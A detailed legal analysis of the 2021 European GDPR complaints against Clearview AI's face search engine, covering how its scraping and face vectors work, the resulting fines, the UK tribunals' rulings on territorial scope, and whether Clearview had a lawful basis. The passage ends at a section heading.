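# The GDPR arguments of Ioannis Kouvakas and Privacy International against Clearview AI

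## Clearview's database, the 2021 complaints and their outcomes

Clearview AI is an American company, founded in 2017, that sells a search engine for faces. A client uploads a photo of a person and gets back other photos that appear to show the same person, each with the address of the web page it came from. Clearview collects these photos by scraping, which means copying them automatically and in bulk from public web pages, without the consent of the people in them. The company worked in secrecy until January 2020, when the New York Times published an investigation of it.

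On 27 May 2021, four European digital rights organisations complained about Clearview to regulators in five countries. One of them, the London-based charity Privacy International, filed in the UK and France. Ioannis Kouvakas, then a legal officer there, spoke publicly in support of the complaints.

The complaints rest on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, and on the UK GDPR, the version the UK kept after Brexit. The UK version governs processing after 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, found no material difference between the two laws' articles on lawfulness, sensitive data and individual rights in its *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2022) against Clearview.

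Personal data is any information about an identifiable living person, called the data subject. The controller is the person or company that decides why and how to process the data. It has most of the duties. It must have a legal ground for the processing, tell data subjects about it, and answer when they ask what data it holds on them. A data protection authority is the public regulator that enforces these rules in one country. Britain's is the ICO, and France's is the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL). An EU authority can order a controller to stop processing data or to delete it, and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the UK the fixed figure is £17.5 million.

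A company with its main office in the EU normally deals with one lead authority, in the country of that office. Clearview has no office in the EU, so the CNIL concluded in its *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022) that each national authority is competent on its own territory. A challenge across Europe therefore needed a separate complaint in each country.

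### One photo's path through the system

Privacy International said on the day of the filing that an "automated image scraper" searches the web and collects any images in which it detects a face, that Clearview's software turns the faces into a biometrics database, and that the company sells access to private companies and police forces around the world. Privacy International was describing the system from outside, whereas the First-tier Tribunal, the UK court that first heard Clearview's appeal against the ICO, heard evidence from the company's General Counsel in November 2022. The Upper Tribunal, in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), reproduced the First-tier Tribunal's findings of fact and left them largely unchanged. These findings are far more detailed than Privacy International's account could have been in 2021, though they come mostly from Clearview's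 own witness.

Clearview runs a general crawler, a program that visits one web page after another and copies photos from public pages, such as a nurse's portrait on a hospital's staff page. It also buys images from contractors, some of whom use scrapers built for a single website. Clearview's own crawler follows robots.txt, the standard file for telling automated visitors to stay out of a site, but the contractors' scrapers do not. Neither can reach pages protected by a password. The CNIL found that the collection also includes stills from online videos, and photos of children as well as adults.

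The crawler copies every image it finds, and software then discards the images without faces. Privacy International got the order slightly wrong when it described a scraper that picks out faces before collecting anything, but this makes no difference for the nurse.

The scraper takes metadata along with the portrait. This includes the web address (URL), any caption or title, the text that appears when a cursor hovers over the image, the file's format and dimensions, and any surviving camera data, such as the date and time. It would also take the profile's link, name and description from a social media page. It does not save the rest of any page.

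Location data are fairly rare in Clearview's images. Many cameras record where a photo was taken, but platforms usually remove that information when a user uploads the file. Clearview's chief executive estimated in June 2020 that 10% of the images had it. A search of 3 billion images in January 2022 found it in 2%, which would be about 400 million photos in a database of 20 billion. It is less clear whether clients see these data. The CNIL thought they could appear in search results. Clearview told the Italian authority, the Garante, that it does not pass them on and that a client can find them only by opening the original photo online, according to the Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Clearview AI* (2022).

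To make the nurse findable, Clearview then uses a machine-learning algorithm to compute a face vector from her portrait, a long list of numbers that work as coordinates. Photos of her from different years should produce vectors closer to each other than to a stranger's. Clearview stores similar vectors near each other, which speeds up the search. This clustering was called "indexing" in the UK proceedings. Clearview keeps the vector, the image and the metadata in three separate stores and uses an identifier to link them when the portrait comes up in a search.

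The CNIL called the vector a "mathematical hash", and Clearview itself spoke of hashing to the Garante. The word is misleading because an ordinary hash of an image file changes completely if one pixel changes, so it cannot help find a second photo of the same face. Clearview does keep a hash of each image file in the metadata, but its search uses the vectors.

Months later, a police officer in another country uploads a security camera picture (the probe image) of an unknown woman. The system computes a vector for it, compares that vector with the stored ones, and shows thumbnails of up to 120 images that are similar enough, most similar first. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber circle a weaker one. The officer sees no percentage and no statement that the faces belong to one person. If nothing is similar enough, the search returns no match. Selecting the nurse's portrait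 opens a larger copy with its URL, which leads to the staff page, where her name and job may well appear. The officer can also attach an alert to the probe image, which goes off when the scrapers copy another matching photo. Clearview keeps the probe image, with the date and time of the search.

According to the Garante's file, three people in Italy who asked Clearview what it held on them received reports listing three, nine and thirteen images, each with its URL.

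Clearview is the controller for building the database, and it did not dispute this before the First-tier Tribunal. The ICO and the tribunal both treated it as a controller together with its client for the searches. The tribunal reasoned that Clearview limits the purposes for which anyone may use the service, and that it runs the matching while the client supplies the probe image. Clearview had argued to the Garante that clients alone are responsible for what they do with the results.

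Privacy International listed both private companies and the police among Clearview's clients. The tribunal, however, accepted that all the clients, including private contractors, carried out criminal law enforcement or national security work, and that none were in the UK or the EU. The ICO did not challenge the evidence for these findings. Five UK law enforcement agencies had earlier run about 721 searches during a trial between June 2019 and March 2020.

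The complaints cited Clearview's own figure of more than 3 billion images in its database. The tribunal estimated that the database held over 20 billion in October 2022 and was growing by 75 million a day. By October 2025, Clearview was claiming more than 60 billion, according to noyb, the Austrian group among the four complainants. At 75 million a day the total would have passed 100 billion by then, so either growth slowed or the tribunal's estimate was too high.

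### The filings of 27 May 2021

On 27 May 2021, Privacy International filed complaints with the ICO and the CNIL, noyb filed in Austria, Homo Digitalis in Greece, and the Hermes Center for Transparency and Digital Human Rights in Italy. Homo Digitalis (2021) published the Greek register number, 3458. The Italian filing is harder to trace because the Garante removed all names from its decision. It is probably the alert that the Garante logged from an unnamed organisation on 25 May, two days before the joint filing date, about Clearview's legal basis, its compliance with general data protection principles and the risks of police use.

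Some of the five submissions drew on access requests that individuals had sent to Clearview. Privacy International added its own technical and legal analysis and summarised the arguments in *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*.

The first of the UK filing's two parts concerns Clearview's own processing. Privacy International argued that UK law applies to the company although it is American, that the photos are personal data and the face data belong to a more strictly protected category, and that Clearview has no lawful basis for collecting or using either. It also accused Clearview of breaching the principles of transparency and purpose limitation, which ties the use of data to the purposes they were collected for.

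Privacy International also argued that police use of Clearview could not meet the separate rules on data processing for law enforcement. It said such use would have no basis in law, and that a privately built database of this kind would be neither necessary nor proportionate.

The French filing makes the same arguments as the UK filing but cites different law. It relies on the EU's GDPR and, for the police, on the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive as implemented in national law. The UK filing relies on the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018. The CNIL recorded in its *Decision n° MEDP-2021-002* (2021) that the complaint covered both the software and its use by law enforcement. The CNIL and the ICO later found breaches only by Clearview.

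Kouvakas's publicly known role in the case is as a spokesman. The press release quotes him, as Legal Officer, saying that European law is very clear about the purposes for which companies can use people's data. He said that extracting facial features, or sharing them with the police and other companies, went "far beyond what we could ever expect as online users". Lucie Audibert, another legal officer, also commented. The submissions are in Privacy International's name, not his, so the arguments in them are the organisation's. His statement touches on two of them, purpose limitation and people's reasonable expectations.

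### What the five authorities decided

Privacy International noted at the time that the regulators had three months to respond. The first formal result, a French order, took six months, and the Austrian decision took almost two years. All five authorities eventually found against Clearview.

At least three of the authorities were already looking into Clearview before the May 2021 complaints, so the complaints cannot be credited with all of these outcomes. Clearview had answered an enquiry from the ICO in July 2020, and the ICO (2022) ran its investigation jointly with the Australian regulator. The CNIL had opened its own investigation in August 2020, after complaints from individuals. In Italy, the Hermes Center wrote in EDRi's *Italian DPA fines Clearview AI for illegally monitoring and processing biometric data* (2022) that its May 2021 complaint had motivated the fine, but the Garante's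 own chronology suggests otherwise. The Garante first acted on press reports, put questions to Clearview on 9 March 2021, and notified the company of the alleged breaches on 22 April, a month before the joint filing.

The dates given for these decisions vary, mostly because some writers use the day of publication. Privacy International gives 16 December 2021, 20 October 2022 and 10 May 2023 for the three French steps. The CNIL took the first two decisions on 26 November 2021 and 17 October 2022, and the third on 13 April 2023, according to the French summary in *Facial recognition* by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, which brings together the EU's national authorities). The ICO dated two notices 18 May 2022 and announced them on 23 May. Privacy International also gives 10 May 2023 for the Austrian decision, so the decision may be a few days older. It dates the Greek decision to 13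 July 2022 and describes the fine as the highest the Greek authority had imposed.

Clearview never told the CNIL its turnover, and the French fine equals the fixed €20 million ceiling, as do the Italian and Greek fines. The ICO announced a provisional fine of just over £17 million in November 2021, but the final fine was less than half of that, equivalent to €9 million. Clearview appealed, and in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled that the ICO had the power to issue the notices and sent the rest of the appeal back to the First-tier Tribunal.

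The Austrian authority did not fine Clearview. According to its summary in the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI*, it ordered Clearview to delete only one complainant's data, whereas the Italian order covers everyone in Italy. In noyb's *Clearview AI data use deemed illegal in Austria, however no fine issued*, the group's lawyer Felix Mikolasch objected that the complainant's situation was probably the same as everyone else's in Austria. The Austrian authority also told Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, as did the Italian authority, according to its summary in the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022).

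| Authority | Complainant in May 2021 | Date of decision | Fine | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNIL (France) | Privacy International | 26 November 2021 | None | Comply with the GDPR within two months |
| | | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and processing data on people in France without a legal basis; delete their data; €100,000 for each day of delay after two months |
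| | | 13 April 2023 | €5.2 million penalty payment | None new |
| Garante (Italy) | Hermes Center | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and processing data on people in Italy; delete their data; appoint an EU representative |
| ICO (UK) | Privacy International | 18 May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Stop processing UK residents' data and delete them |
| Hellenic Data Protection Authority (Greece) | Homo Digitalis | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in Greece and delete them |
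| DSB (Austria) | noyb | By 10 May 2023 | None | Delete the complainant's data; appoint an EU representative |

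## Whether European data protection law reaches Clearview

All five decisions against Clearview depend on Article 3 of the GDPR, which sets the law's territorial scope. Article 3(1) covers any company with an establishment in the EU. Clearview has none, so the complaints had to rely on Article 3(2). It covers a foreign controller that processes data on people in the EU if the processing is "related to" either offering them goods or services (Article 3(2)(a)) or monitoring their behaviour within the EU (Article 3(2)(b)). The UK GDPR has the same two rules for people in the UK.

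Privacy International argued that Clearview met both. It used access requests from its own staff to show that Clearview was processing data on people in the UK. This part of the case has caused little difficulty since. The First-tier Tribunal thought it inevitable that a database of billions of faces would include some from the UK.

### Offering services to people in Europe

To argue that Article 3(2)(a) applied, Privacy International cited trials by UK police forces, which did take place, and a Clearview sales map, which is evidence of the company's intentions. Those intentions matter because under Recital 23, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, the test is whether a company "envisages" offering services to data subjects in the EU. A website that is merely accessible there is not enough to show this, but a mention of customers there may be.

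The weak premise is that selling to a police force counts as offering a service to data subjects. A police force cannot be a data subject because it is not an individual. The nurse whose portrait Clearview copied is a data subject, but Clearview did not offer her a service.

The Court of Appeal dealt with part of this problem in *Soriano v Forensic News* (2021). Mr Soriano, who lived in the UK, wanted to sue an American news website and its journalists over articles about him. The Upper Tribunal quoted Lord Justice Warby's approach to Article 3(2)(a), under which the person whose data a company processes need not be the person it offers a service to, as long as the processing and the offer are related. He added that the words could have a narrower meaning, which nobody in the case had argued for. On his approach, Article 3(2)(a) could cover the nurse's data because of an offer to somebody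 else.

The recipient of the offer must still be a data subject, however, so the argument probably works only if the individual officers who tried the software count as recipients. The wording allows this, but it is a strained way to describe a sale to a public body.

Clearview replied that it has no clients in the UK or the EU, and the First-tier Tribunal accepted this. The ICO pointed out that Clearview could take on commercial clients later, but the tribunal judged the service as it stood when the ICO issued its notices in May 2022. The UK trials had ended in March 2020, before the UK GDPR took effect, so at best they support a claim about a short period under the EU GDPR.

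All five authorities found that Article 3(2)(b) applied. The ICO's notices relied on nothing else.

### Monitoring people's behaviour

In its argument on Article 3(2)(b), Privacy International drew on Recital 24 and on the Hamburg data protection authority, which had already applied the GDPR to Clearview in an individual's case. The test in Recital 24 is whether people are "tracked on the internet", including whether their data may later be used to profile them, particularly to take decisions about them or to predict their behaviour.

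Clearview may be monitoring people's behaviour, since it collects photos of the same person from many sites over the years and lets a client retrieve them together. Under the EDPB's guidelines on territorial scope, however, collecting or analysing people's data online does not automatically count as monitoring. It depends on the controller's purpose, and especially on any later analysis of behaviour. Clearview could argue that it only matches faces and that any study of behaviour is done by its clients. The UK tribunals therefore had to decide whether building the database is itself monitoring and, if not, whether monitoring by the clients is enough.

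### The First-tier Tribunal's decision of October 2023

The First-tier Tribunal heard the jurisdiction dispute over three days in November 2022 and apologised for taking almost a year to decide it. The Upper Tribunal later reproduced the First-tier Tribunal's reasoning in full.

The tribunal began with "behaviour", which neither law defines. It required more than evidence that a person was alive and in front of a camera, which any photo provides. It settled on a grammatical test, under which a description of behaviour will include a verb. Behaviour therefore includes where a person is, what they are doing, what they are wearing and whom they associate with, but not their height, hair colour or name. The sample search results the tribunal saw easily met this test, because they showed people's jobs and relationships, whether they smoked or drank, and whether the police had arrested them.

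The tribunal noted that Recital 24 uses the word "tracked", not "tracking", and concluded that a single search could amount to "monitoring". A client might use one search to establish where somebody was at a particular time, or to build a narrative from photos taken on different dates. Identifying a person would not be monitoring on its own, but Clearview's clients wanted to learn more than who the person was. One client had used a search to work out where a person would be, and then apprehended them.

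The ICO also argued that Clearview itself monitors people when it sorts their faces. The tribunal rejected this "indexing case" because neither the face vectors nor their grouping depends on people's behaviour. It called the sorting "an automated, mathematical exercise".

The tribunal then found that Clearview's processing was "related to" its clients' monitoring, because the clients could not do this monitoring without the database, and the database had no purpose except to serve them. It again drew on *Soriano*, where Warby had thought it arguable that the journalists monitored Mr Soriano when they gathered and analysed information about his behaviour, and that publishing the articles was processing related to that monitoring.

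*Soriano* is weaker support than the First-tier Tribunal assumed. The Court of Appeal was deciding only whether Mr Soriano's claim had a real prospect of success, which he had to show before he could serve it on defendants abroad. The same defendants also did both the monitoring and the publishing, but the tribunal wrongly believed that these were done by separate parties, as with Clearview and its clients.

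The monitored behaviour also had to take place in the UK. Every search compares the probe image with the stored vectors, including those of people in the UK, but foreign police mostly investigate crimes in their own countries and are less likely to match someone in the UK. The tribunal still thought it more likely than not that clients monitored some people in the UK, since some investigations cross borders.

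Clearview was therefore within the law's territorial scope, but it won on material scope (the kinds of activity the law covers). Article 2(2)(a) exempts any use of personal data in an activity "outside the scope of Union law". Both sides accepted that the EU and the UK cannot regulate a foreign government's policing. All of Clearview's clients did law enforcement or national security work, so the tribunal held that Clearview's own processing was outside the law too. The UK GDPR has the same exclusion in Article 3(2A), so the result was the same for the period after Brexit.

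The tribunal gave almost no reason for extending the exclusion from the clients to their supplier, and the Upper Tribunal called the conclusion a non sequitur. Clearview had not asked for this extension, and its barrister, Anya Proops KC, conceded that the company had based its jurisdiction case on territorial scope.

### Privacy International's intervention in 2025

The ICO appealed on four grounds. Clearview defended the result and gave four further reasons why Article 3(2)(b) did not apply. In April 2025 Privacy International asked to intervene in support of some of the ICO's grounds. The Upper Tribunal allowed it 25 pages of written argument and 30 minutes at the June hearing, later extended to 40. Privacy International also filed Greek, Austrian and Dutch decisions against Clearview, but the judges did not rely on those decisions because the tribunal was not admitting new factual evidence.

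Privacy International's barrister, Marie Demetriou KC, concentrated on Article 2(2)(a). She argued that the phrase "outside the scope of Union law" concerns only the division of powers between the EU and its member states. On her reading, the article confirms that the GDPR does not apply to matters the member states kept under their own control, such as national security and foreign policy. It does not need to mention foreign states, because international law already prevents the EU from regulating them. A private company that works for a foreign state must therefore rely on international law for any protection.

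The EU's Court of Justice had already held that the exceptions in Article 2(2) must be read strictly. In a Latvian case about drivers' penalty points, it limited Article 2(2)(a) to state authorities' work on national security and activities of the same kind. Road safety did not qualify, although it is a state function.

The ICO read the phrase more broadly, so that it also covered the activities of foreign states. Both barristers accepted that this made no practical difference, since on either reading Clearview would have to show that international law protected it.

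Proops replied that if the treaties and international law already protected states, Article 2(2)(a) must protect someone else, because lawmakers do not write provisions that have no effect. She proposed that it exempts private companies whose processing is so closely tied to a state's work that regulating them would regulate the state "by the back door". She said a client's processing and Clearview's become "two sides of the same coin" when the client uploads a probe image.

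### The Upper Tribunal's answer

The Upper Tribunal adopted Privacy International's reading in its decision of 6 October 2025. Proops had herself compared the EU to a members' club, and the judges thought it would be strange for a club's rules to deal with non-members. They also thought Article 2(2)(a) had a modest but legitimate purpose, which was to reassure member states that the GDPR respected their powers.

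They also argued that her point about pointless legislation counted against her own reading. If international law already protected companies like Clearview, her reading would make the article just as redundant. If it did not, her reading meant that the legislators had chosen to exempt companies they were free to regulate, and nothing in the text suggested that.

The judges also did not accept that the two sets of processing merge. The client's upload and Clearview's search are separate tasks, done one after the other, and Clearview had done the scraping and computed the stored vectors long before.

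The nearest precedent was *Schrems II* (2020), on Facebook's transfers of data from Ireland to its American parent company. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR applied to the transfers even if American security agencies might process the data afterwards. Facebook had an establishment in the EU, so the case does not settle whether the GDPR applies to Clearview at all. But the ruling makes it hard to argue that a company's own commercial processing is exempt because a foreign state may later use the data.

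#### Monitoring without anyone watching

The Upper Tribunal also found that Clearview itself monitors behaviour. Jamie Susskind, for the ICO, gave the example of a hotel that leaves a camera recording in its lobby. The judges agreed that this is monitoring even if nobody ever watches the recording, because the hotel has made it possible for somebody to do so. They held that automated collection, sorting and storage of data can be monitoring if the controller does it with a view to possible later profiling, including by another controller.

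The judges thought the First-tier Tribunal had looked too narrowly at the face vectors and had left out the photos and text that Clearview stores with them. One man's entries filled about 90 pages of the evidence. They showed him with a child, smoking, performing a song and carrying a handgun, and included police mugshots. Clearview had all of this ready before any client searched for him. Proops objected that the company does not sort its data by behaviour. The judges answered that anyone who wants to monitor people would sort the data by person, which face vectors make possible.

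This is probably the most contestable part of the decision. The judges accepted that neither *Soriano* nor the EDPB's guidelines support treating mere collection as monitoring. They relied instead on the automated sorting and on Clearview's purpose. Their reasoning depends heavily on purpose, since an ordinary search engine also collects and sorts material about people automatically. But the evidence of Clearview's purpose was good, because its "Lunch and Learn" marketing materials presented the service as a way to learn about people as well as to identify them.

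#### Monitoring by somebody else

The judges gave a second basis for jurisdiction in case they were wrong about that. They said Article 3(2)(b) can apply to one controller because of monitoring by another. The article refers to "the monitoring" of people's behaviour and does not specify who must do it.

Clearview argued that the law was aimed at whoever does the monitoring, and that a supplier cannot know what its clients do with their results. Proops conceded that on an ordinary reading of the words her client would be in "grave difficulty". She relied instead on the principle that courts should be slow to apply laws abroad, which she said required the narrowest meaning the words could bear. The Upper Tribunal refused to apply the principle this way because Article 3(2) is expressly about companies abroad. It also found that Clearview knew in general terms how clients used the service, because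 it had sold it to them for that use.

The EDPB's guidelines only partly supported the ICO. In their examples, a supplier processes data on the instructions of the company that does the monitoring, whereas Clearview runs its database for itself. The judges acknowledged this difference but thought the examples still showed that one party's processing can be related to another's monitoring.

Clearview also argued that Article 3(2)(b) should ignore its clients' monitoring if that monitoring is outside the GDPR. The judges found nothing in the wording to support this. The ICO had pointed out that, under this argument, if a British police force became a client, no data protection law would cover Clearview's use of the data, although separate law enforcement rules would cover the force's use.

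The ICO's unsuccessful ground was that the First-tier Tribunal should have considered whether the UK trials gave the ICO jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal dismissed this ground because the ICO had not pursued the point before the First-tier Tribunal, either in its 77-page response to Clearview's appeal or in its later submissions. The judges therefore did not decide that question, and Privacy International's argument under Article 3(2)(a) remains untested in the UK tribunals.

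Brick Court Chambers' headline, *Upper Tribunal agrees with Privacy International on extra-territorial reach of the GDPR* (2025), fairly describes the ruling on Article 2(2)(a), where the judges preferred Privacy International's reading to both the ICO's and Clearview's. But on monitoring, they mostly adopted the ICO's arguments. Privacy International's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* also welcomed the ruling on monitoring as important at a time when AI and biometrics are increasingly used to track people.

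### The Court of Appeal hearing of October 2026

The Upper Tribunal gave permission for a further appeal, according to a December 2025 update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. According to *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope of GDPR* (Crane, 2026), Clearview and the ICO have the same leading barristers as in 2025.

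Privacy International intervened again, with an 18-page written argument. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, used it to describe Clearview's three grounds of appeal, so this account of them comes from an opponent:

- Ground 1 is that Clearview does not itself monitor the behaviour of people in the UK.
- Ground 2 is that its processing is not "related to" monitoring by its clients.
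- Ground 3 is that the processing is exempt from the UK GDPR in any case, because it is part of a service to foreign states.

Clearview has to win Ground 1 and at least one of the other grounds. Privacy International argued that if Clearview itself monitors people, the court must dismiss the appeal, because the company does not claim state immunity for its own activities. If Clearview does not monitor people itself, it can avoid the law by showing either that its clients' monitoring is irrelevant (Ground 2) or that their status protects its processing (Ground 3).

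Privacy International supported the ICO on Grounds 1 and 2 but argued only Ground 3 in detail. It argued that state immunity belongs to states, and that a private company does not acquire it by working for them. The law that the Upper Tribunal had set out a year earlier largely supports this. Immunity covers a state's servants and agents, since otherwise a claimant could get round it by suing them instead. It covers a separate company only for acts done "in the exercise of sovereign authority". Clearview had told that tribunal that it was not an agent of its clients and did not carry out state activities, and had stressed its independence from them. *The Data Brief*, published by 5 Essex Chambers, also took the view that immunity does not cover commercial activities.

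It is less clear whether the clients' private contractors are protected. The First-tier Tribunal found that they carry out law enforcement or national security functions, but the Upper Tribunal considered this too vague to show that they exercise a state's authority. Clearview had the burden of proof and had not shown what tasks the contractors performed or on what terms. Even if it could, that would protect the contractors, and Clearview would still need to explain why the protection extends to it as their supplier.

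Clearview also told the Court of Appeal that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). The Upper Tribunal had held that the ICO's jurisdiction cannot depend on whether its action was proportionate, which should be decided at the later hearing on the notices themselves.

The Court of Appeal does not appear to have given judgment by 6 December 2026. If Clearview loses, the First-tier Tribunal will then consider whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was justified. If Clearview wins, the UK notices will probably be overturned without any tribunal having decided either question.

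## Whether Clearview had a lawful basis for copying photos and making face vectors

How much Clearview has to justify depends on the kind of data it holds. Every controller needs a legal ground, known as a lawful basis, from the list in Article 6. Article 9(1) also bans the processing of certain sensitive data, known as special-category data, unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies. These include data about health, religion, political opinions and ethnic origin, as well as biometric data that the controller uses to identify a person uniquely.

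Privacy International argued that Clearview's photos and face vectors are both biometric data. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. It gives "facial images" as an example, which helps the argument about photos. Recital 51 counts against that argument because it treats photographs as biometric data only when they are processed by a specific technical means that can uniquely identify or authenticate a person.

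### Photos and face vectors

Suppose the nurse from the hospital's staff page posts a holiday photo of herself and a friend on a public blog, and Clearview's crawler copies it. At this point Clearview holds ordinary personal data about both women, because people who know them could recognise them. The CNIL pointed out that other people could identify them by comparing the photo with one that has a name attached.

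The software then computes a vector for each face, and these two vectors are biometric data. The Garante described the result as "512 vectors" that follow the lines of a face, which probably means one vector of 512 numbers. The holiday photo looks the same, but a client with a picture of either woman can now find it without knowing her name.

The First-tier Tribunal took this view in reasoning that the Upper Tribunal reproduced. It held that the photos and the text stored with them are personal data, and that the vectors are special-category data. When it responded to the ICO, Clearview did not dispute that the vectors are biometric. The definition covers data that merely allow identification, so it would cover the vectors even if the system only reports a likeness and leaves the client to decide who the person is. The tribunal also found that Clearview had scored above 99% accuracy in a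 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The ICO also counted every search as new processing of everybody's vectors, because the system treats each person in the database as a possible match. The nurse's biometric data are therefore used whenever any client searches for anyone.

None of the three authorities agreed with Privacy International that a photo is biometric data as soon as Clearview copies it. The CNIL and the ICO treated the vector as separate from the source image, and the Garante wrote that making the vector turns an ordinary image into a biometric one.

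This part of Privacy International's argument was probably too broad, but the case is nearly as strong without it. Clearview copies photos in order to make vectors from them, and the CNIL assessed the whole process together because it had a single commercial purpose. Some of the photos are also sensitive because, as the Garante noted, images and metadata from the website of a religious group, trade union or political party can reveal beliefs or membership.

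The EU's Court of Justice later strengthened that point in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's collection of data from other websites and apps. It held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9.

### Why Clearview needed both a lawful basis and an exception

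Privacy International argued that Clearview needed a lawful basis under Article 6 for all its data, and also an exception under Article 9(2) for the special-category data. An exception lifts the ban on using sensitive data, but the controller still needs a lawful basis for using them. The Garante agreed that special-category data require both. The Court of Justice settled the point in EU law in December 2023, in a German case about an employee's health data.

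The controller must also prove that it meets both requirements, and Clearview made little attempt to do so. It argued at length to the ICO that UK law did not apply to it, but offered no alternative defence in case it did. The ICO took this as accepting that any such defence would be "hopeless". The CNIL asked Clearview directly which lawful basis it relied on and got no answer. Clearview told the Garante only that Google's search engine presumably complied with European law, so Clearview's processing must be lawful too.

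The authorities therefore had to work out for themselves which of the six lawful bases in Article 6 Clearview might rely on. Clearview had not asked anyone for consent, and the CNIL ruled out contract, legal obligation, vital interests and public tasks because of the nature of the processing. That left legitimate interests, which the Garante thought Clearview was implicitly invoking when it compared itself to Google.

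Under Article 6(1)(f), the controller or a third party must have a legitimate interest, and the processing must be necessary for it. The controller must then show that the interests and rights of the data subjects, especially children, do not outweigh that interest.

### Profit and the interests of future clients

Privacy International argued that profit alone can never be a legitimate interest, citing *Google Spain* (2014). In that case, a Spanish man wanted Google to stop showing old newspaper notices about his debts to people who searched for his name. The Court of Justice held that a search engine processes personal data separately from the websites it links to. Searching for a name gives anyone a structured overview of the person, from which they can build a profile. The court considered this interference with privacy too serious for the operator's economic interest alone to justify.

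The comparison with Clearview is good because a face search can produce the same kind of overview, even when the searcher does not know the person's name. But the court was explaining why Google's interest was outweighed, having already accepted in the same judgment that a search engine can rely on legitimate interests. Privacy International used a ruling about balancing interests to argue that Clearview failed at the earlier step of having an interest at all.

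Later EU case law went against this premise. In *KNLTB* (2024), the Dutch tennis association had sold its members' details to sponsors, one of which offered gambling. The Dutch data protection authority fined the association, reasoning that an interest is legitimate only if the law specifically recognises it. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that a commercial interest can be legitimate as long as it is not contrary to the law.

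The decisions against Clearview do not depend on the premise. The Garante accepted profit as Clearview's legitimate interest but found that people's rights outweighed it. The CNIL likewise assumed that an economic interest might count and went on to weigh it against people's rights. Both approaches are compatible with *KNLTB*, which came two years later. UK tribunals may take that ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

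Clearview could also rely on its clients' interest in solving crimes, since Article 6(1)(f) covers the interests of third parties. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, responded to the ICO's provisional fine by saying the company had helped police solve "heinous crimes", according to ITPro's *Clearview AI faces £17 million fine for violating UK data protection laws*. Privacy International answered that the interests of future clients cannot justify collecting data before those clients have asked for anything.

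A 2019 ruling of the Court of Justice on security cameras in a Romanian apartment block supports this. The court held that an interest must exist at the time of the processing and must not be hypothetical. When Clearview copies the nurse's holiday photo, no police force is looking for her, and probably none ever will be. But the court did not require a crime to have happened before residents could install cameras. Clearview could reply that it always has some clients with open investigations, and that a database is useful to them only if it already exists.

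*SCHUFA* (2023) came closer to Clearview's practice. A German credit agency had copied insolvency records from a public register so that it could answer enquiries from future customers. The Court of Justice left a German court to weigh the interests and decide whether this was lawful while the records were public, but it forbade the agency to keep them for longer than the register did. Collecting data for future clients is therefore not always unlawful, contrary to Privacy International's claim. Clearview's position is much weaker for the photos it keeps after they have disappeared from the web.

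*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* also weakens the crime-fighting argument. In that case, the Court of Justice held that a private company like Meta cannot in principle claim a legitimate interest in sharing information with the police to fight crime, because doing so is unrelated to its business. Clearview can answer that serving the police is its business, but that makes its interest commercial. The CNIL likewise considered the processing solely commercial, whether or not police forces used the search engine.

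UK law has since become more favourable to this kind of claim. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, including detecting and preventing crime, which a controller can rely on without the balancing step. The processing must still be necessary, and the ban on using special-category data still applies. The change came three years after the ICO's notices, so it does not help Clearview defend what it did before the notices.

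### Necessity and balance

Neither the CNIL nor the Garante decided whether the processing was necessary. Clearview can reasonably argue that it was, because an unknown suspect could be anyone and a search limited to known offenders would miss many people. But the test is strict. In *KNLTB*, the Court of Justice suggested that the tennis association could have asked its members for consent before passing on their details.

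Clearview's own conduct also suggests that it does not need every face. After a legal settlement in May 2022, it blocked searches of photos whose location data placed them in Illinois and stopped making vectors from images that its software could link to the state. Its filter also looks for web addresses with words such as "Chicago". The filter must miss many photos, since few have location data. But if Clearview can do without photos from Illinois, it is hard to see why it needs photos of people in Britain or France, where it has no clients. Its best answer is probably that foreign police sometimes investigate people from those countries.

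In the balancing test, the CNIL emphasised how much Clearview can gather about one person, how many people it affects, and that it holds a biometric template for each of them. It also thought that people who put photos online do not expect a company to use them for facial recognition. The Garante also considered the children in the photos, and saw a serious risk to privacy and to protection from discrimination and automated processing.

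The First-tier Tribunal later found some facts that were better for Clearview than Privacy International had supposed. It found that Clearview does not arrange the database to reveal a person's ethnicity or relatives, though Privacy International had raised the possibility that the system groups faces by ethnicity. It also found that the algorithm concentrates on what makes each face unique, and that nobody can transfer the vectors to another system, such as a phone's face lock, which makes them less dangerous if they leak.

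On these findings, the intrusion is less serious, but it remains. The text beside a photo can still reveal a person's origin, and according to the Garante, the metadata may include nationality and language. The CNIL's main complaint was that Clearview can pick one person out of billions, and the tribunal's findings on accuracy support this.

The weakest part of the authorities' reasoning is that they weighed only Clearview's profits against the privacy of millions of people, which made the result obvious. They did not weigh the interests of crime victims or the police, although Article 6(1)(f) allows for the interests of third parties. Clearview had not asked them to. If it does so at a full hearing, the balance will be closer, but the company will still have to explain why the police need a database made up almost entirely of people whom nobody suspects of a crime.

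### Data "manifestly made public" by the person

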